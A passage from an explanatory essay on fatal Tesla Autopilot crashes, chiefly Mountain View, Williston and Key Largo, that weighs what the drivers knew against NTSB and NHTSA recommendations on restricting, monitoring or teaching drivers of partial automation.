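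He also had little reason to think that Tesla had fixed the fault. The car had received new software on 12 March but steered towards the barrier again a week later.

His knowledge could help only if he recalled it in time. The broken line marking the exit lane begins 1,540 feet before the barrier, so the car reached it about ten seconds before steering left. A glance at the road in those ten seconds might have reminded him where he was. After the car steered left, he still had nearly three times as long as he had needed on the earlier occasions. But someone absorbed in a game could miss both the line and the car's move to the left.

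The fault was also intermittent. Investigators examined 15 days of his morning commutes and found only the two incidents. On the three mornings between the text and the crash, Autopilot and the game were both active at some point in the drive, and they found no similar incident in the records. Those uneventful drives may have made him less wary of the fault he had seen on the 19th, or his quick corrections may have convinced him that he would always catch the car in time.

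His knowledge did not prevent the crash, but it may have helped him four days earlier, on 19 March. The game had been active that morning too, yet his hands were on the wheel when the car steered left. He may have put the phone down for the junction because he knew about it.

### Other crashes, and a driver's testimony

In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot was following another vehicle on a motorway in Culver City, California. The vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine, and the Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph. A warning sounded half a second before impact. The NTSB attributed the crash partly to inattention and over-reliance, but its summary does not establish whether the driver knew that adaptive cruise control might ignore a stationary vehicle.

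A crash much like the one at Williston happened in March 2019 at Delray Beach, Florida, when a lorry crossed the path of a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 68 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how the car passed under the trailer and lost its roof, killing the driver. The NTSB again found over-reliance, which it inferred from the driver's failure to react.

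A crash at Key Largo, Florida, the following month led to sworn testimony from the surviving driver about what he had believed, which these cases lack. George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had believed the car would brake for an obstacle. Tesla argued that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million.

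McGee was mistaken about what the car would do, so a plain statement of its limits could have corrected him without explaining the sensors. The verdict settled who was liable but did not establish how many drivers share his mistake. In 2024, however, after a much larger investigation of Autopilot crashes, NHTSA concluded that there was a critical gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency attributed the gap to weak monitoring of drivers combined with few restrictions on their use of the system, rather than to poor instruction alone.

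### Drivers who never reach the files

Investigators study drivers who crashed, so their reports leave out the driver who knows that her car drifts at a certain junction and takes the wheel there every morning. The Mountain View files record two such successful interventions, on 27 February and 19 March, but only because the same driver later died in a crash.

Suppose 1,000 drivers know about a fault and 1,000 do not, and each driver encounters it ten times. If those who know fail to respond once in 1,000 encounters and the others once in 100, there will be about 10 crashes in the first group and 100 in the second. Knowing about the fault would have prevented about 90 crashes, but an investigator who studied only the first group's 10 crashes would find that every driver had known about it, and might conclude that knowing does not help.

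To avoid this error, researchers need to know how often drivers use the automation and how often they correct it. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report crashes and the miles driven with such systems on. When investigators later asked Tesla for any analysis of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on, the company's lawyer said it had none.

A comparison with ordinary driving would also help. Autopilot steered the Tesla into the triangle at Mountain View, but other drivers had evidently ended up there without it. A Toyota Prius had crushed the crash cushion 11 days before the Tesla hit it, and vehicles had struck the cushion at least five times in three years.

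Investigators also have to work out after a crash what the driver knew, and some of their sources are much more reliable than others. The text message of 19 March is strong evidence because the driver wrote it before he had anything to explain. Relatives' memories are weaker evidence. His wife said that he never played games while driving, but the phone logs show that the game was active during his commute on five mornings in a row. McGee testified under oath, but he did so six years after the crash, in a case about who was to blame. Like the drivers who rated their trust after hitting the bag, he may have remembered a belief that made sense of what he had done.

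### Restricting, monitoring or teaching

After the Williston crash, the Board asked six manufacturers to prevent drivers from using partial automation outside the conditions it was designed for, and to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. After the Mountain View crash, it asked for performance standards for driver monitoring and for phones that disable distracting functions in a moving vehicle. The Board did not recommend teaching drivers more about their cars in either report.

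In a statement on the Williston crash, Hart wrote that very few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget it, ignore it or experiment to see how far they can push the car. The NTSB also cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. Tesla told investigators that the driver determines where Autopilot is acceptable. The NTSB replied that a system that depends on drivers being always attentive and sufficiently knowledgeable is "designed to fail".

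An advantage of restrictions and monitoring is that they do not depend on what the driver knows. NHTSA has defined misuse as deliberately acting against a system's intended use while understanding its limitations. By that definition, nobody can say whether the Williston driver misused Autopilot. If Autopilot had been unavailable on roads with crossing traffic, he would have had to steer for himself whether or not he understood its limitations.

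The same restriction would probably not have helped in Mountain View, because Highway 101 is a divided road with exit ramps, the kind of road Tesla intended Autopilot for. The car would have had to detect that the lane markings were too faint. Tesla later added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the system detects unusual lane lines, but the Board could not say whether the alert would have prevented the crash.

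A camera that tracked the driver's eyes might have detected him playing the game earlier in the journey. Once the Tesla steered left, though, the camera would have had to act sooner than the Mach-E's, which waits five seconds, because the car hit the barrier 5.9 seconds later.

The Williston and Key Largo crashes are the strongest case for better instruction. A driver who knew that the car could not detect crossing traffic, or that it might not brake for an obstacle, would at least have had a reason to watch the road. The Board did not test such instruction, so its investigations do not show that it fails. In the Mountain View crash, however, it is hard to see what instruction could have added, because the driver already knew more about that junction than any manual could have told him.
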